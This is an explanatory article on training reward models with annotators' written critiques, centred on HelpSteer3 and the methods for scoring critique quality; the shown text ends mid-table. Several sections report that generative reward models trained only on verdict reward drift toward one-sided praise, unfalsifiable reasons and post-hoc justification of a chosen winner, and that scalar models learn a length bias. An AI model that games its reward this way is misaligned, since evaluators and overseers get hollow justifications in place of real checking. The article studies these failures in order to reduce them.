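# Critiques from non-expert annotators as training data for reward models

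## What reward models learn from, and where written critiques come in

A reward model is a machine-learning model that estimates how highly people would rate text written by another model. Developers of large language models use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of training in which a chatbot's answers are scored and the chatbot learns to write answers that score well. This requires scoring more answers than people can grade, so developers collect thousands of human judgments, train a reward model on them, and use it to grade the rest. The chatbot then learns from any errors the reward model makes in predicting human judgments.

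In most of these judgments, an annotator, someone paid to judge items of data, reads a user's request (the prompt) and two responses to it, and records which response is better. This verdict is a preference label, and it sometimes includes a strength such as "slightly better" or "much better". Some annotators also write a critique, which explains what is good or bad in a response or why one response is better than another. A critique of one or two sentences is a justification. Critiques take longer to write than labels and cost more, so anyone who commissions them needs to know how a reward model can use them.

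### From labels to a score

The older design is the scalar reward model, which reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta, and added a small layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of a response into one number. They trained it with a form of the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

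P(people prefer A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

The probability that the model gives to the higher-scoring response depends only on the gap between the two scores. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The loss on each pair is −log of the probability that the model gave to the response the annotator chose. If that probability is 27%, the loss is 1.31 and training makes a large correction; at 95%, the loss is 0.05 and little changes. The team's variant multiplies the loss by the recorded strength of the preference, so "much better" weighs three times as much as "slightly better".

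The same team then used its reward models to train the chatbot. For each prompt the chatbot wrote four answers, and training made an answer more likely if it scored above the average of the other three and less likely if it scored below. On Arena Hard, where another AI model judges answers to 500 difficult user requests, the chatbot's score rose from 62.4 to 87.0 with a reward model trained on English data. It rose to only 69.8 with one trained on data in other languages, although the second reward model had been more accurate on RM-Bench, a standard test for reward models (82.4% against 79.9%). Part of the difference may come from the prompts, since each run used the prompts from its own reward model's training data. Still, a project that chooses a reward model by benchmark accuracy alone could pick the wrong one.

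### What a single label leaves out

One pair of responses is enough to see the difficulty. A user asked for "powerful ads" for a product called Tips, with the message that one should play one's game in advance to relieve stress, and added "count limit 100". Annotators preferred response B. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, print both responses in full, together with the annotators' reasons, which they had GPT-5 split into separate points. The two responses differ in at least ten ways:

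| Difference | Response A | Response B | In the annotators' reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product name | missing | in every ad | yes, for B |
| Length | over 100 characters, with hashtags | under 100 characters | yes, for B |
| Hashtags | in every ad | none | yes, for B |
| "Play in advance" | present | missing | yes, against B |
| Number of ads | four | three | no |
| Label on each ad | none | names the ad's angle | no |
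| Heading that claims to meet the limit | none | present | no |
| Emoji | none | present | no |
| Bold type | none | present | no |
| Call to download or get the product | none | present | no |

The preference label for this pair, "B is better", carries one bit of information, and even a six-step scale of strength carries at most 2.6 bits. The label does not distinguish the missing product name from the emoji. It also omits that one of the four reasons is a fault in B, which the annotators thought less serious than A's faults. When the Bradley–Terry loss raises B's score, it also raises the score of whatever features the network can detect in B, and the features that are easiest to detect are likely to gain the most.

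The reasons also show that the annotators took "count limit 100" to mean characters. If the user meant words, response A was also within the limit, and one of the three points in B's favour no longer holds. A project manager could notice and correct this from the reasons, but not from the label alone.

Large numbers of labels partly fix this problem. If responses with hashtags lose even when both responses are the same length, the network can learn about hashtags separately from length. This works less well for features that usually occur together, as length and quality often do. RM-Bench pairs a correct response with one that contains an inserted error, sometimes a single changed word. When both responses were short, the English reward model from *HelpSteer3-Preference* scored the correct one higher in 84.6% of pairs. When only the incorrect response was long, this fell to 59.8%. The multilingual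 reward model, built from the same starting model with the same method, fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%, so the English model's bias toward length very probably came from its labels. A critique can separate length from correctness within a single pair ("longer, but the date is wrong"), but whether a reward model benefits depends on how its training uses the critique.

### Generative reward models and the outcome reward

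A generative reward model reads a prompt and two responses, writes a critique, and then predicts which response wins (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *EnGRICH*). Developers usually train it by reinforcement learning with an outcome reward, which *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines as 1 if the predicted winner matches the human label and 0 otherwise.

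The usual algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model assess the same pair several times and compares the attempts with one another. If six of eight attempts name the right winner, the average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.75) / 0.43, about +0.58, and each wrong one about −1.73. Every word of an attempt receives the same advantage, so a faulty critique that happens to end in the right verdict is rewarded as much as a sound one. If all eight attempts are right, or all eight wrong, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the pair.

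NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* uses a graded reward. Its generative model predicts a helpfulness score for each response and the strength of the preference between them. The reward falls in proportion to the distance between these predictions and the human ratings, with a penalty of 100 for a malformed answer. The reward doesn't depend directly on the critique's text, so here too the model learns to write critiques only through the predictions they lead to.

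Even so, writing before judging seems to help. Trained on all parts of the same data, the scalar model reached 78.5% on RM-Bench and 68.9% on JudgeBench (a similar test covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding), and the generative model reached 82.7% and 75.1%. The two results are not directly comparable, because the generative model started from a language model already trained to reason at length. From the scalar model's starting point, the generative approach reached only 72.5% and 53.4%. The generative model also took 3,264 node-hours to train, against 30 for the scalar model, and used more than a hundred times the computation for each judgment. Wang and colleagues considered it much less practical for RLHF, though *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* has since used a generative reward model for that purpose.

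### Where a critique can enter

A scalar reward model outputs only a number, so there is no text for a human critique to correct. The critique can still help before training starts, by improving the label. Wang, Liu and colleagues argue that annotators weigh the two responses more carefully when they must give reasons. If so, critiques have some value even if nobody trains on them.

A second possibility is to convert the critique into yes-or-no questions. In *RLBFF* (2025), researchers at NVIDIA extract principles from written feedback, along with whether the response satisfies each one (accuracy of information: yes; code readability: no), and train the reward model to predict whether a response satisfies a given principle. The reward model can also read a critique alongside the response. People can't write a critique for every answer the reward model scores, so another model has to. *HelpSteer3*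 (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that critiques from general-purpose language models help less than critiques from a model trained to write them. Human critiques can be used to train such a model.

The connection is more direct for a generative reward model, since its output already contains a critique. Developers can fine-tune the model to imitate human critiques. They can add a process reward, which gives credit for the quality of the critique as well as for the verdict, for instance by counting how many of the human's main points the model also makes. Or they can use human critiques to teach a second model to write rubrics, which list the points a good critique of a particular pair should cover, and grade the reward model against those. Li and colleagues use this last method. Their data have the usual proportions, with human critiques for 12,000 of the 60,000 preference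 pairs and only labels for the other 48,000.

### Kinds of annotator

Critique writers differ in how projects recruit them and what they know. A crowd worker takes small tasks from an open online marketplace. A contractor works through a data vendor, a company that recruits, instructs and checks annotators for clients. Either is a non-expert annotator if they have no professional knowledge of the item's subject. A specialist annotator is a contractor whom the vendor accepted after seeing proof of a relevant degree, work experience or language skill. An expert reviewer is a practising professional in the subject, such as a physician reviewing medical answers, or a trained reviewer who works to a professional standard.

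All of these terms except crowd worker and contractor depend on the item. A software engineer with ten years of experience is a specialist on a Python function and a non-expert on a question about drug interactions, and a vendor that does not sort the work may assign the engineer both. A fluent Korean speaker can tell whether a Korean answer reads naturally but may be no better than anyone else at judging whether its chemistry is right. So a claim that "experts" wrote a set of critiques means little unless the reader knows which items each of them judged.

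Sorting prompts therefore matters as much as recruiting annotators. For the dataset that most recent experiments use, the vendor's staff classified prompts by hand and sent the scientific ones to annotators with scientific degrees. Any scientific prompts they missed would have stayed with the general pool of annotators.

### HelpSteer3

HelpSteer3 is a dataset that NVIDIA released in 2025 under a licence that permits commercial use. It contains real user prompts, mostly from public collections of chatbot conversations, and pairs each prompt with two responses from a pool of 17 language models. Annotators wrote a critique of 2 to 10 sentences for each response, then gave a preference label and justified it in one or two sentences. Three to five people judged each item, and the release includes critiques only from the three whose preference labels were closest, roughly 245,000 critiques in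 total.

| Part | Preference pairs | Responses with critiques | Vendor | Condition for admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 (46.0%) | 37,276 (45.7%) | Scale AI | general screening |
| STEM | 4,918 (12.2%) | 9,836 (12.0%) | Scale AI | degree in a relevant subject |
| Code | 8,857 (21.9%) | 18,404 (22.5%) | Scale AI | work experience in software engineering |
| Multilingual | 8,063 (19.9%) | 16,126 (19.8%) | Translated | fluency in the language |
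| All | 40,476 | 81,642 | | |

More than 7,000 annotators in over 80 countries worked on the feedback, and more than 6,400 annotators, possibly including some of the same people, supplied the preference labels. The rules for admitting annotators come from NVIDIA's own papers, which use the word "specialist" only for the STEM, Code and Multilingual parts.

Later papers use "expert" more loosely. Wang, Liu and colleagues call all of HelpSteer3 "expert-annotated", but the recruitment rules don't support that label for the General part, which is nearly half of the data. Only the STEM and Code parts, about 34% of the preference pairs, required any credential in a subject, and even there a degree or a job in software is less than a hospital or a court would expect of an expert. The label matters less for that paper's test set, which drew 250 examples from each of the four parts, so General made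 up a quarter of it before filtering. The training data, however, came from all of HelpSteer3.

General annotators were not required to have subject knowledge, but some surely had it. The General and STEM pools have similar shares of annotators in the United States (57.3% and 58.9%) and the United Kingdom (16.9% and 17.0%), whereas the Code pool has large groups in India and Egypt, so General and STEM may well have shared people. Agreement on the labels is also about equal, with a weighted Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.896 for General and 0.894 for STEM. However, removing outlying judgments and items with large disagreements raised these figures, and annotators who lack the same knowledge can agree on the same mistake.

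Li and colleagues take all their human critiques from HelpSteer3, Wang, Wang and colleagues train on it, and the atomic reasons in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* come mostly from it, so agreement among these papers partly reflects a single set of annotators. The HelpSteer3 guidelines also required annotators to skip any request for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice. The dataset therefore offers almost no evidence about those fields, where non-expert and expert reviewers probably differ most.

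## What a useful critique contains

A reward model can reach the right verdict and still write a bad critique. Wang, Wang and colleagues give an example about the causes of the French Revolution. Answer A lists several causes, including an economic crisis, social inequality and Enlightenment ideas. Answer B attributes the revolution mainly to the weakness of Louis XVI. A generative reward model judged both answers factually correct and chose A for its better structure. The human critic also preferred A, but because B was wrong about the main cause. Outcome reward gives the model full credit, although anyone who relied on its critique would think B was accurate.

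In the paper's other example, a user wants a comforting message for a friend who has lost his job. Message A offers sympathy, reassures the friend that his worth doesn't depend on his employment, and suggests meeting for coffee. Message B breezily says that the company didn't deserve him, everything happens for a reason, and he shouldn't stress too much. The model objected that A's "I'm so sorry to hear" might sound too sombre, and chose B for its energy. The human critic wrote that B plays down the friend's pain and dismisses his feelings. The paper's caption describes this as a correct verdict supported by a nitpick, which can't be right as printed, since the model chose B and the human critique faults only B. The example probably contains a mistake. It still illustrates a nitpick, because the complaint about A may be true but hardly anyone would choose between the messages on that basis.

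The same paper has a simple way of describing what a preference label leaves open. Suppose that the quality of a response y is a weighted sum:

quality(y) = w₁z₁(y) + w₂z₂(y) + … + w_K z_K(y)

Suppose a response's quality is a weighted sum of its scores z on attributes such as accuracy and tone, where each weight w is the importance of that attribute for the prompt. A label shows only which response has the larger sum. If one answer about the French Revolution is both more accurate and better structured than another, a reward model that puts all its weight on accuracy will predict the label correctly, and so will one that puts all its weight on structure. The two models will disagree when the better-structured answer is less accurate. In a critique, an annotator can also state which attributes differ, by how much, and how much each one matters.

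Seven features help a critique do this. For each, the table gives a weak and a useful sentence about the two pairs above or the pair of advertisements for Tips from the previous section. The weak sentences in the first and fourth rows follow what the model wrote, and the others are illustrations.

| Feature | Pair | Weak sentence | Useful sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is correct | Revolution | "Both responses are factually correct." | "B is wrong about the main cause." |
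| Locates the fault | Revolution | "B contains historical errors." | "B's opening sentence gives the king's weakness as the main cause." |
| Cites checkable evidence | Job loss | "B lacks empathy." | "B tells a friend who has just lost his job 'don't stress too much'." |
| Names the core reason | Job loss | "A's 'I'm so sorry to hear' may sound too sombre." | "The user asked for comfort, and B plays down the loss." |
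| Compares both responses | Revolution | "A is comprehensive." | "A covers taxation and the cost of war; B covers neither." |
| Shows how serious the fault is | Ads | "B leaves out 'play in advance'." | "B leaves out 'play in advance', but A leaves out the product's name, which is worse." |
| Suggests a repair | Job loss | "B could be more supportive." | "Cut 'everything happens for a reason' and offer to meet, as A does." |

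### Truth, place and evidence

A useful critique must first be correct, because a reward model trained to match human reasons is also rewarded for matching wrong ones. Wang, Liu and colleagues give an example in which a user wanted to stop futurize, a tool that converts Python 2 code to Python 3, from adding certain import lines. The annotators criticised the command-line options in both answers and described the one in answer A as incorrect or nonexistent. A model trained on outcome reward alone produced a critique praising A for using the actual option. An annotator who had never used futurize could easily have written the same praise, and a reward model trained to agree with that annotator would learn to reward invented options.

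Locating the fault matters because it is hard to do by guessing. Wang, Wang and colleagues point out that a comparison has only two possible verdicts, so a guess is often right, whereas a guess at the answer to a mathematics problem is almost always wrong. A correct answer in mathematics therefore usually means that the reasoning was sound, but a correct verdict is much weaker evidence of this. "B contains errors" is nearly as easy to guess as the verdict, since it fits most losing responses and a model can write it without reading B closely. "B's opening sentence gives the wrong main cause" fits few other responses, so a model that makes the same point as the human has very likely read the sentence.

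A useful critique supports its reason with evidence that someone else can check. One of the writing tasks in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* asked for a popular science article about an experiment with a laser system called Oz. Response B called Oz a professor, named the wrong journal and invented a research institute. Anyone can confirm the first mistake from the prompt, which describes Oz as equipment, and the second with a web search. With evidence like this, a reviewer can discard false reasons before training starts, and an automatic matcher can check whether a model's critique makes the same point. An annotator also wrote "language is smooth and fluent" about this pair, but neither a reviewer nor a matcher can do much with that comment, and the researchers' clean-up step removed it.

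A critique can cite evidence that is easy to find but proves little. In the Tips example, OpenAI's o3-mini preferred B partly because B's heading described the ads as "Under 100 Characters". o3-mini accepted that claim without checking it, whereas the annotators had compared the actual lengths. B's ads did meet the limit, so the verdict was right, but the same reason would have supported a bad response if the heading had been false.

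### Which reasons count, and how much

Wang, Wang and colleagues define a core reason as one strong enough to justify the choice on its own. In their tests, core reasons were on average a better guide to whether a critique was sound than all reasons together. Nitpicks can do harm when training rewards a model equally for each reason it matches. Suppose an annotator lists one decisive error and four typos. A model that finds only the typos gets 80% of the reward, and a model that finds only the decisive error gets 20%. If the annotator leaves out the typos, the first model gets no reward and the second gets all of it.

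The paper's matching instructions are even stricter when the human critique identifies a fatal error, meaning a critical factual error, a harmful statement or a fundamental misunderstanding. That error is then the only human reason that counts. If giving the wrong cause of the French Revolution qualifies as a fatal error, a model critique that discussed only structure would earn no credit.

A critique that justifies a preference needs to compare the two responses, because the preference depends on the difference between them. "A is comprehensive" doesn't justify preferring A by itself, since B may be more comprehensive, though the sentence can still be useful in a critique of A alone. The HelpSteer3 guidelines, printed in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, forbid annotators to mention the other response when they explain a helpfulness rating, and leave the comparison to the short justification of the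 preference label. A project that collects only the longer helpfulness explanations has to reconstruct the comparison from two separate texts.

The guidelines also have a good example of how some mistakes are more serious than others. A user asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. One response correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong. The other names England but gets the date and city right. The guidelines tell annotators to prefer the first response, even though it contains more mistakes, because the user asked for the winner. A critique that only lists the mistakes would teach a reward model to count them, and so to prefer the England response. An annotator who adds that the first response gets the winner right, and that this was the question, supplies the weights in the sum above.

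### Repairs

Although a reward model only has to judge responses, a critique's suggested repair can help train it by creating better training pairs. If someone edits a response as the critique suggests and changes nothing else, the two versions differ in one respect, and a label on the pair teaches the model about that difference alone. This would help a reward model distinguish length from quality, for example.

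For *HelpSteer3*, NVIDIA had a second group of annotators edit responses according to the critiques. To improve an editing model, it trained a reward model to prefer good edits to unchanged copies and to edits that ignored the feedback. The paper cites several earlier reports, including one by Chen and colleagues in 2023, that language models can correct code or reasoning when they receive good feedback. NVIDIA wanted to know whether the same held for general requests.

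The system uses one model to answer, another to criticise and a third to edit. On Arena Hard, the unedited answers scored 85.0, answers edited without critiques scored 84.5, and answers edited with critiques scored 86.4. Each score has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so the result is suggestive at best. On AlpacaEval, where the requests are easier, editing without critiques scored higher than editing with them (67.4 against 64.4). The paper concludes that critiques help mainly with hard tasks, where the editor needs to know what to change.

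Many of the critic model's critiques described the quality of an answer without suggesting an improvement. The system generated ten critiques for each answer and passed up to three to the editor. The team estimated that about two of these were usable. They then generated more critiques and ranked them by how many words such as "however", "improve" and "lack" they contained. They estimated that they needed 64 critiques to get 16 useful ones, and the Arena Hard score rose from 87.0 with two useful critiques to 89.0 with 16.

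The critic model may have inherited this habit. It learned by imitating annotators who were asked to explain a helpfulness rating, which they could do well without suggesting a fix. Asking for longer critiques is unlikely to solve the problem. When NVIDIA had a general-purpose model criticise and edit its own answers without training it for the task, its critiques were four to five times as long and often called for more detail. The answers grew from about 2,200 characters to about 3,600, but the Arena Hard score fell slightly, from 85.0 to 84.6.

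Wang, Wang and colleagues ran a similar test of critiques from two reward models, one trained with human critiques and one on outcome reward alone. Another model edited the same answers and was told to change only what the critique called for. On HumanEval+, a set of programming problems, 87.2% of the edited answers were correct with critiques from the model trained on human critiques and 82.3% with critiques from the other, a difference of eight problems out of 164. The gaps on mathematics and on Arena Hard were smaller but in the same direction. This is fairly direct evidence that human critiques made the model's own critiques more usable, though the editor was a strong model and may have fixed errors that the critiques didn't point out.

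A critique written to support a verdict can also omit what an editor most needs. In one HelpSteer3 conversation, a user claimed that "Geoffrey Hurd" had admitted to being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher. One response assumed that the user meant Geoffrey Howe, and the other replied that it knew of no such person. An annotator noted that Hurd's real first name was Douglas. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* used GPT-5 to split the annotators' comments into separate reasons, and GPT-5 discarded this remark as extraneous. That is defensible when the goal is a verdict, since both responses missed the point and the remark favours neither. But it may be the most valuable remark in the set for anyone trying to write a better answer.

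### Three kinds of reason and seven flaws

Wang, Liu and colleagues sorted the reasons in model-written critiques into three kinds. An evidence-grounded reason cites something concrete, such as the exact location of an error. A criterion-grounded reason names a professional-sounding standard without locating the problem ("the code has a logical error"). A generic or style reason is a broad claim such as "Response B is more detailed". Before training, most of the model's reasons were evidence-grounded, but training on outcome reward alone shifted them towards the other two kinds. When the researchers also rewarded agreement with human reasons, the evidence-grounded share reached 98.7%.

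They then had DeepSeek-R1, another language model, check whether each reason had any of seven flaws. The last column of the table relates each flaw to the features above.

| Flaw tag | What earns the tag | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Style only | The reason concerns format, length or tone, with nothing on content | A core reason, in most cases |
| Generic correctness | It calls one response more correct without citing evidence | Evidence |
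| Generic relevance | It calls one response more relevant without pointing to specific content | Location |
| One-sided praise | It praises one response without comparing it with the other | Comparison |
| Unfalsifiable | Nobody could confirm or refute it from the two responses | Evidence |
| Non sequitur | Its conclusion does not follow from its premises | Sound reasoning |
| Contradiction | It conflicts with another reason in the same critique | Correctness |

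One-sided praise changed the most. It accounted for 17.76% of reasons before training, 61.97% after training on outcome reward alone, and 0.05% when the reward also depended on human reasons. Style-only and unfalsifiable reasons also became more common under outcome reward alone. Adding human reasons to the reward brought style-only reasons back to about their starting level and reduced generic correctness, generic relevance and unfalsifiable reasons almost to zero. The paper gives only a chart for non sequiturs and contradictions.

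A reward that depends only on the verdict probably doesn't sustain checking, because checking a response takes effort and adds little to the chance of a correct verdict. The researchers also suggest that the model often picks a winner first and then praises it. That would fit the rise in one-sided praise, but the tags describe only the finished reasons, so they can't show whether the model picked the winner first.

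These tags test the form of a reason more than its truth. The claim that a nonexistent futurize option was the real one might pass all seven, because it is specific and about content. Likewise, 98.7% is the share of reasons that cite something concrete, and some of what they cite may be wrong. The unfalsifiable tag can also flag good reasons. On a strict reading, it applies to the human critique of answer B, because nothing in the two answers establishes what caused the French Revolution. Much of what an expert knows about a subject can't be checked against the answers alone either, so a project that used the tag as a filter could delete some of its best reasons.

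The fall to 0.05% also depends on how the researchers prepared the human reasons. They instructed GPT-5 to keep only points about problems or errors and to leave out neutral or vague statements. The lists that the model learned to match therefore contained very little praise, so the model got almost no reward for praising a response. The result is good evidence that a reward model can unlearn empty praise when the reference reasons are filtered this way. Raw critiques from annotators may not have the same effect, since they may contain plenty of empty praise.

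### A change of vocabulary

Wang, Wang and colleagues also compared the words that two reward models used in critiques of HelpSteer3's validation pairs. The models had the same configuration, but only one was trained with human critiques. That model used 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, while the other, trained on outcome reward, used 1,633. Words more typical of the first model included "unusable", "critical", "incorrect" and "unrelated", while the second used words such as "provides", "comprehensive", "clear", "engaging" and "helpful" more often.

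The researchers take this as a sign that human critiques made the model more specific, but the evidence supports only the conclusion that it moved from praise to criticism. "Incorrect" is no more specific than "clear" unless the critic adds what is incorrect, and "B is incorrect" alone would get the generic-correctness tag. The model trained on outcome reward used "specific" and "lacks" more often, although NVIDIA treated "lack" as a sign of constructive criticism when it ranked critiques. Length may also explain part of the larger vocabulary, because longer texts contain more different words and the paper doesn't report how long the critiques were. Still, "unusable" indicates how serious a flaw is and "unrelated" names a way of failing the request, so the shift is at least in a useful direction.

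### Critiques that people wrote

Almost all of these rates describe critiques written by models, so applying them to crowd workers is an inference. It has some support, because a worker who is paid the same for careful and careless critiques has an incentive to skip the checking, which takes time, much like a model under outcome reward. But a model reaches 62% one-sided praise after many rounds of training on a single signal, and no annotator has been through anything comparable. The percentages shouldn't be used as estimates of how often people write this way.

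HelpSteer3 provides some direct evidence that people write generic sentences. GPT-5 removed comments saying that one response was better because it was "less subjective", that a response was "perfectly helpful", and that a response "correctly identifies the episode" of a television series. The researchers checked 93 of GPT-5's lists and found them faithful to the annotators' reasons, but they don't report what share of the sentences it removed. The guidelines caused some of these generic sentences, because they required every critique of a response to open by stating how helpful it was, on a scale from "not" to "perfectly".

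The editing stage gives a rough measure of how many human critiques an editor could act on. Editors received three critiques with each response. NVIDIA afterwards discarded any critique that called the response perfectly helpful, and any whose points a language model did not find in the editor's summary of changes. On average, 2.3 of the three critiques (about 77%) remained, with 2.5 for code and 2.0 for languages other than English. The comparison with the critic model's much worse record favors the annotators, because NVIDIA had already set aside the responses that most of them found perfect or useless, leaving those with something to repair.

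Critiques also vary in length by subject, averaging 519 characters for code and 339 for answers in languages other than English. *HelpSteer3* attributes this to the prompts, since code gives an annotator concrete faults to point out and the multilingual requests tended to be simple. But the code critiques, though about 50% longer, went with only about 12% more reasons. In the test set that Wang, Liu and colleagues built from these critiques, code pairs averaged 4.58 separate reasons after cleaning and multilingual pairs 4.08. The true gap in reasons may be larger, because the researchers kept only pairs with three to seven reasons, having found that lists outside that range often came from poor feedback.

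## How to measure the quality of a critique

A project manager can't tell from the number of reasons in a critique whether the reasons are true or whether they decided the verdict. To find out, someone has to compare the critique with errors the project planted, an expert's opinion, a list of other people's reasons, a response revised on the critique's advice, or the annotator's own verdict. The table starts with the procedure that depends most on knowing the truth beforehand.

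| Procedure | What the project needs first | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant errors and count those found | Responses with errors in known places | Overlooked errors | Whether the critic can tell a serious fault from a trivial one |
| Ask an expert to check the critique | Someone who knows the subject | False reasons | Whatever the expert overlooks too |
| Match the reasons against a list | A list of good reasons for that pair | Right verdicts with different or missing reasons | True reasons that aren't on the list |
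| Revise the response and grade the result | An editor, and a way to grade the revision | Critiques too vague to act on | Reasons that justify a verdict but suggest no repair |
| Infer the verdict from the critique | Only the critique and its author's label | Critiques that don't support their verdict | False reasons |

### Planting errors

The project plants an error by changing one detail, such as a date or a sign in an equation, in a response it knows to be correct. It gives the altered response to the annotator like any other item. RM-Bench tests reward models on inserted errors, and the method works equally well with people. Scoring is almost mechanical because the project knows where each error is. A critique earns credit for pointing to the altered detail, but not for complaining of "some inaccuracies".

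Recall can be measured as the share of planted errors that an annotator finds. Estimating it precisely takes a fair number of planted errors. An annotator who finds 12 of 20 has a recall of 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 78%, so the annotator could be a weak critic or a good one.

Recall alone can't identify an annotator who finds fault with everything, so the project also needs unaltered responses, where any reported error should be a false alarm. But if a language model wrote an unaltered response, it may contain errors that nobody planted, and an annotator who reports one deserves credit.

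Planted errors should also be about as hard to find as natural ones. *CRITICEVAL* (Lan, Zhang et al., 2024) is a benchmark that tests how well language models criticise. Its annotators sorted the errors in model-written responses into obvious, complex (hard to correct) and subtle (hard to notice). Obvious errors made up 75% of the errors in low-quality responses but only 20% in high-quality ones, where 48% were subtle. Planting only obvious errors would therefore measure how well annotators critique poor responses, which recent chatbots write less and less often.

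Planting errors in responses and checking whether annotators find them works best for factual answers and code, where a planted error, such as a changed date, is known to be wrong. It works less well for tone, because changing one word won't reliably make a comforting message dismissive. It also doesn't measure whether annotators judge correctly how much each error matters.

### Asking an expert

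In adjudication, an expert reads the prompt, the responses and the critique, marks each reason as true or false, and notes what the critique left out. This works on natural errors and on faults of tone as well as fact. *CRITICEVAL* contains a list of failings that could serve as a scoring sheet. A critique may:

- miss errors, or offer no useful suggestion;
- call correct content wrong;
- contain false statements of its own;
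- be needlessly complicated, repetitive or irrelevant.

A critique of two responses can also fail by not really comparing them or by preferring the wrong one. In critiques by language models, the most frequent failing was omission when the model judged one response and lack of an effective comparison when it judged two. Omissions and inaccuracies also tended to go with low scores.

Experts disagree with one another, and researchers should know by how much before they treat expert scores as the truth. Lan and colleagues had three people score each critique of a single response and measured agreement by rank correlation, where 1 means that two judges put the critiques in the same order. The average human correlation was 0.79 for these critiques and 0.77 for critiques of two responses. Researchers can't expect any cheaper method to agree with experts much better than experts agree with one another.

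Adjudication is slow, and its accuracy depends on the adjudicator's knowledge of the item. If a second contractor from the general pool checks a critique of an answer about drug interactions, the result is a second non-expert opinion.

### Matching reasons against a list

An alternative is to have people judge a set of response pairs once, turn their critiques into a list of reasons for each pair, and compare every later critique with the list. A language model can do the comparing, so checking each additional critique takes little work.

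The pair of advertisements for Tips shows what this adds to checking the verdict. Wang, Liu and colleagues gave the pair to two OpenAI models, o3-mini and o3. Both preferred response B, as the annotators did, so both score 100% on accuracy. The list had four reasons:

| Annotators' reason | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| A leaves out the product's name, and B includes it | missed | found |
| A uses hashtags, which don't suit advertisements | missed | missed |
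| A exceeds 100 characters, and B doesn't | missed | found |
| B leaves out "play in advance" | missed | found |
| Reasons recovered | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

o3-mini's reasons concerned B's heading, emoji and labels. Trusting the heading's claim about length earned it nothing for the length limit, so its score is 0% and o3's is 75%.

Wang, Liu and colleagues call this score rationale consistency. A language model compares the human list with the list of reasons from the model under test, and credits each human reason with 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. They instruct it to prefer low scores and to give nothing for a vague reason. In one of their examples, annotators objected that a story had confused two characters called Hinata. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote only that response A "has a Hinata dragon", which received 0.25. It missed the other two reasons, so its score for that pair was 0.25 / 3, or 8.3%.

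If S_k is the total credit for pair k, and h_k is the number of human reasons for that pair, then over N pairs

rationale consistency = (1/N) × (S₁/h₁ + S₂/h₂ + … + S_N/h_N).

The total S_k comes from one-to-one matching, meaning that each model reason can count towards only one human reason, and the other way round. Without this rule, a model could write one broad reason such as "B ignores the instructions" and collect credit several times. Among all the permitted ways to pair up the reasons, the formula uses the one with the highest total. Suppose there are two human reasons and two model reasons, with these credits:

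| | Model reason 1 | Model reason 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Human reason 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Human reason 2 | 0.75 | 0 |

If human reason 1 is matched with model reason 1, its best match, then human reason 2 scores 0 and the total is 0.75. If human reason 1 is matched with model reason 2 instead, human reason 2 can be matched with model reason 1, and the total is 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25, which is the total used.

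The printed instructions don't quite fit the formula, because under them the matching model returns only the best match for each human reason. In the example above, it would return model reason 1 twice, and a program that then enforced the one-to-one rule would have no record of the 0.5 credit. To find the true maximum, a project should have the matching model return the credit for every pair of human and model reasons.

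### Precision, recall and F1

Rationale consistency is a form of recall, so a model can raise it by listing more reasons. A critique that mentioned all ten differences between the two advertisements would recover the whole list, although it would have picked out nothing. Precision exposes this, because it is the share of the critique's reasons that match the list. F1 combines the two. If a critique states a reasons, the list has h reasons, and M is the total credit from one-to-one matching, then

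precision = M / a,  recall = M / h,  F1 = 2M / (a + h).

| Critique of the advertisements | Reasons stated | Matched | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions every difference | 10 | 4 | 40% | 100% | 57% |
| States o3's three matching reasons | 3 | 3 | 100% | 75% | 86% |
| States o3's three and two others | 5 | 3 | 60% | 75% | 67% |

Wang, Liu and colleagues deal with the problem differently, by having every model list the same number of reasons in tests, for example five. This limits some scores, because a model that lists five reasons can recover at most 83% of a list of six and 71% of a list of seven. Wang, Wang and colleagues use F1, because a model they trained on recall learned to write far too many critical points.

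Li and colleagues also use F1 with one-to-one matching. Their system extracts the reasons from a model's critique without showing the extracting model the human list, which might otherwise lead it to read a human reason into a vague sentence.

A matching score can also focus on the core reasons. *R-Align* (2026) has a language model identify the decisive factors in a human critique, ignoring politeness and boilerplate, and then check whether the reward model's critique names them explicitly. This is close to what a project manager wants to know, but the score depends on the language model's judgment of which reasons were decisive.

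### Can a language model check critiques on its own?

Asking a strong language model whether a critique is right would be cheaper than using the human list. *ReflectRM* (2026) takes this approach, prompting a judge model to pick the more insightful, accurate, fair and well-reasoned of two critiques of the same pair of responses. The prompt includes no human critique and tells the judge to ignore the critiques' length and order.

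Wang, Wang and colleagues tested a simpler version. They drew 49 items at random from HelpSteer3, took a reward model's critique of each, and labelled every critique by hand as correct or not. They then tested how well three language models could reproduce these labels with each of three methods. In the first, the judge model directly classified the critique as correct or not. In the second, it extracted all the reasons from the reward model's critique and the human critique and measured how similar they were. The third did the same with core reasons only. The table gives the share of the 49 labels that each combination of model and method reproduced.

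| Judge model | Asked outright | All reasons: F1 / recall / precision | Core reasons: F1 / recall / precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.5% | 85.7% / 93.9% / 79.6% | 91.8% / 91.8% / 89.8% |
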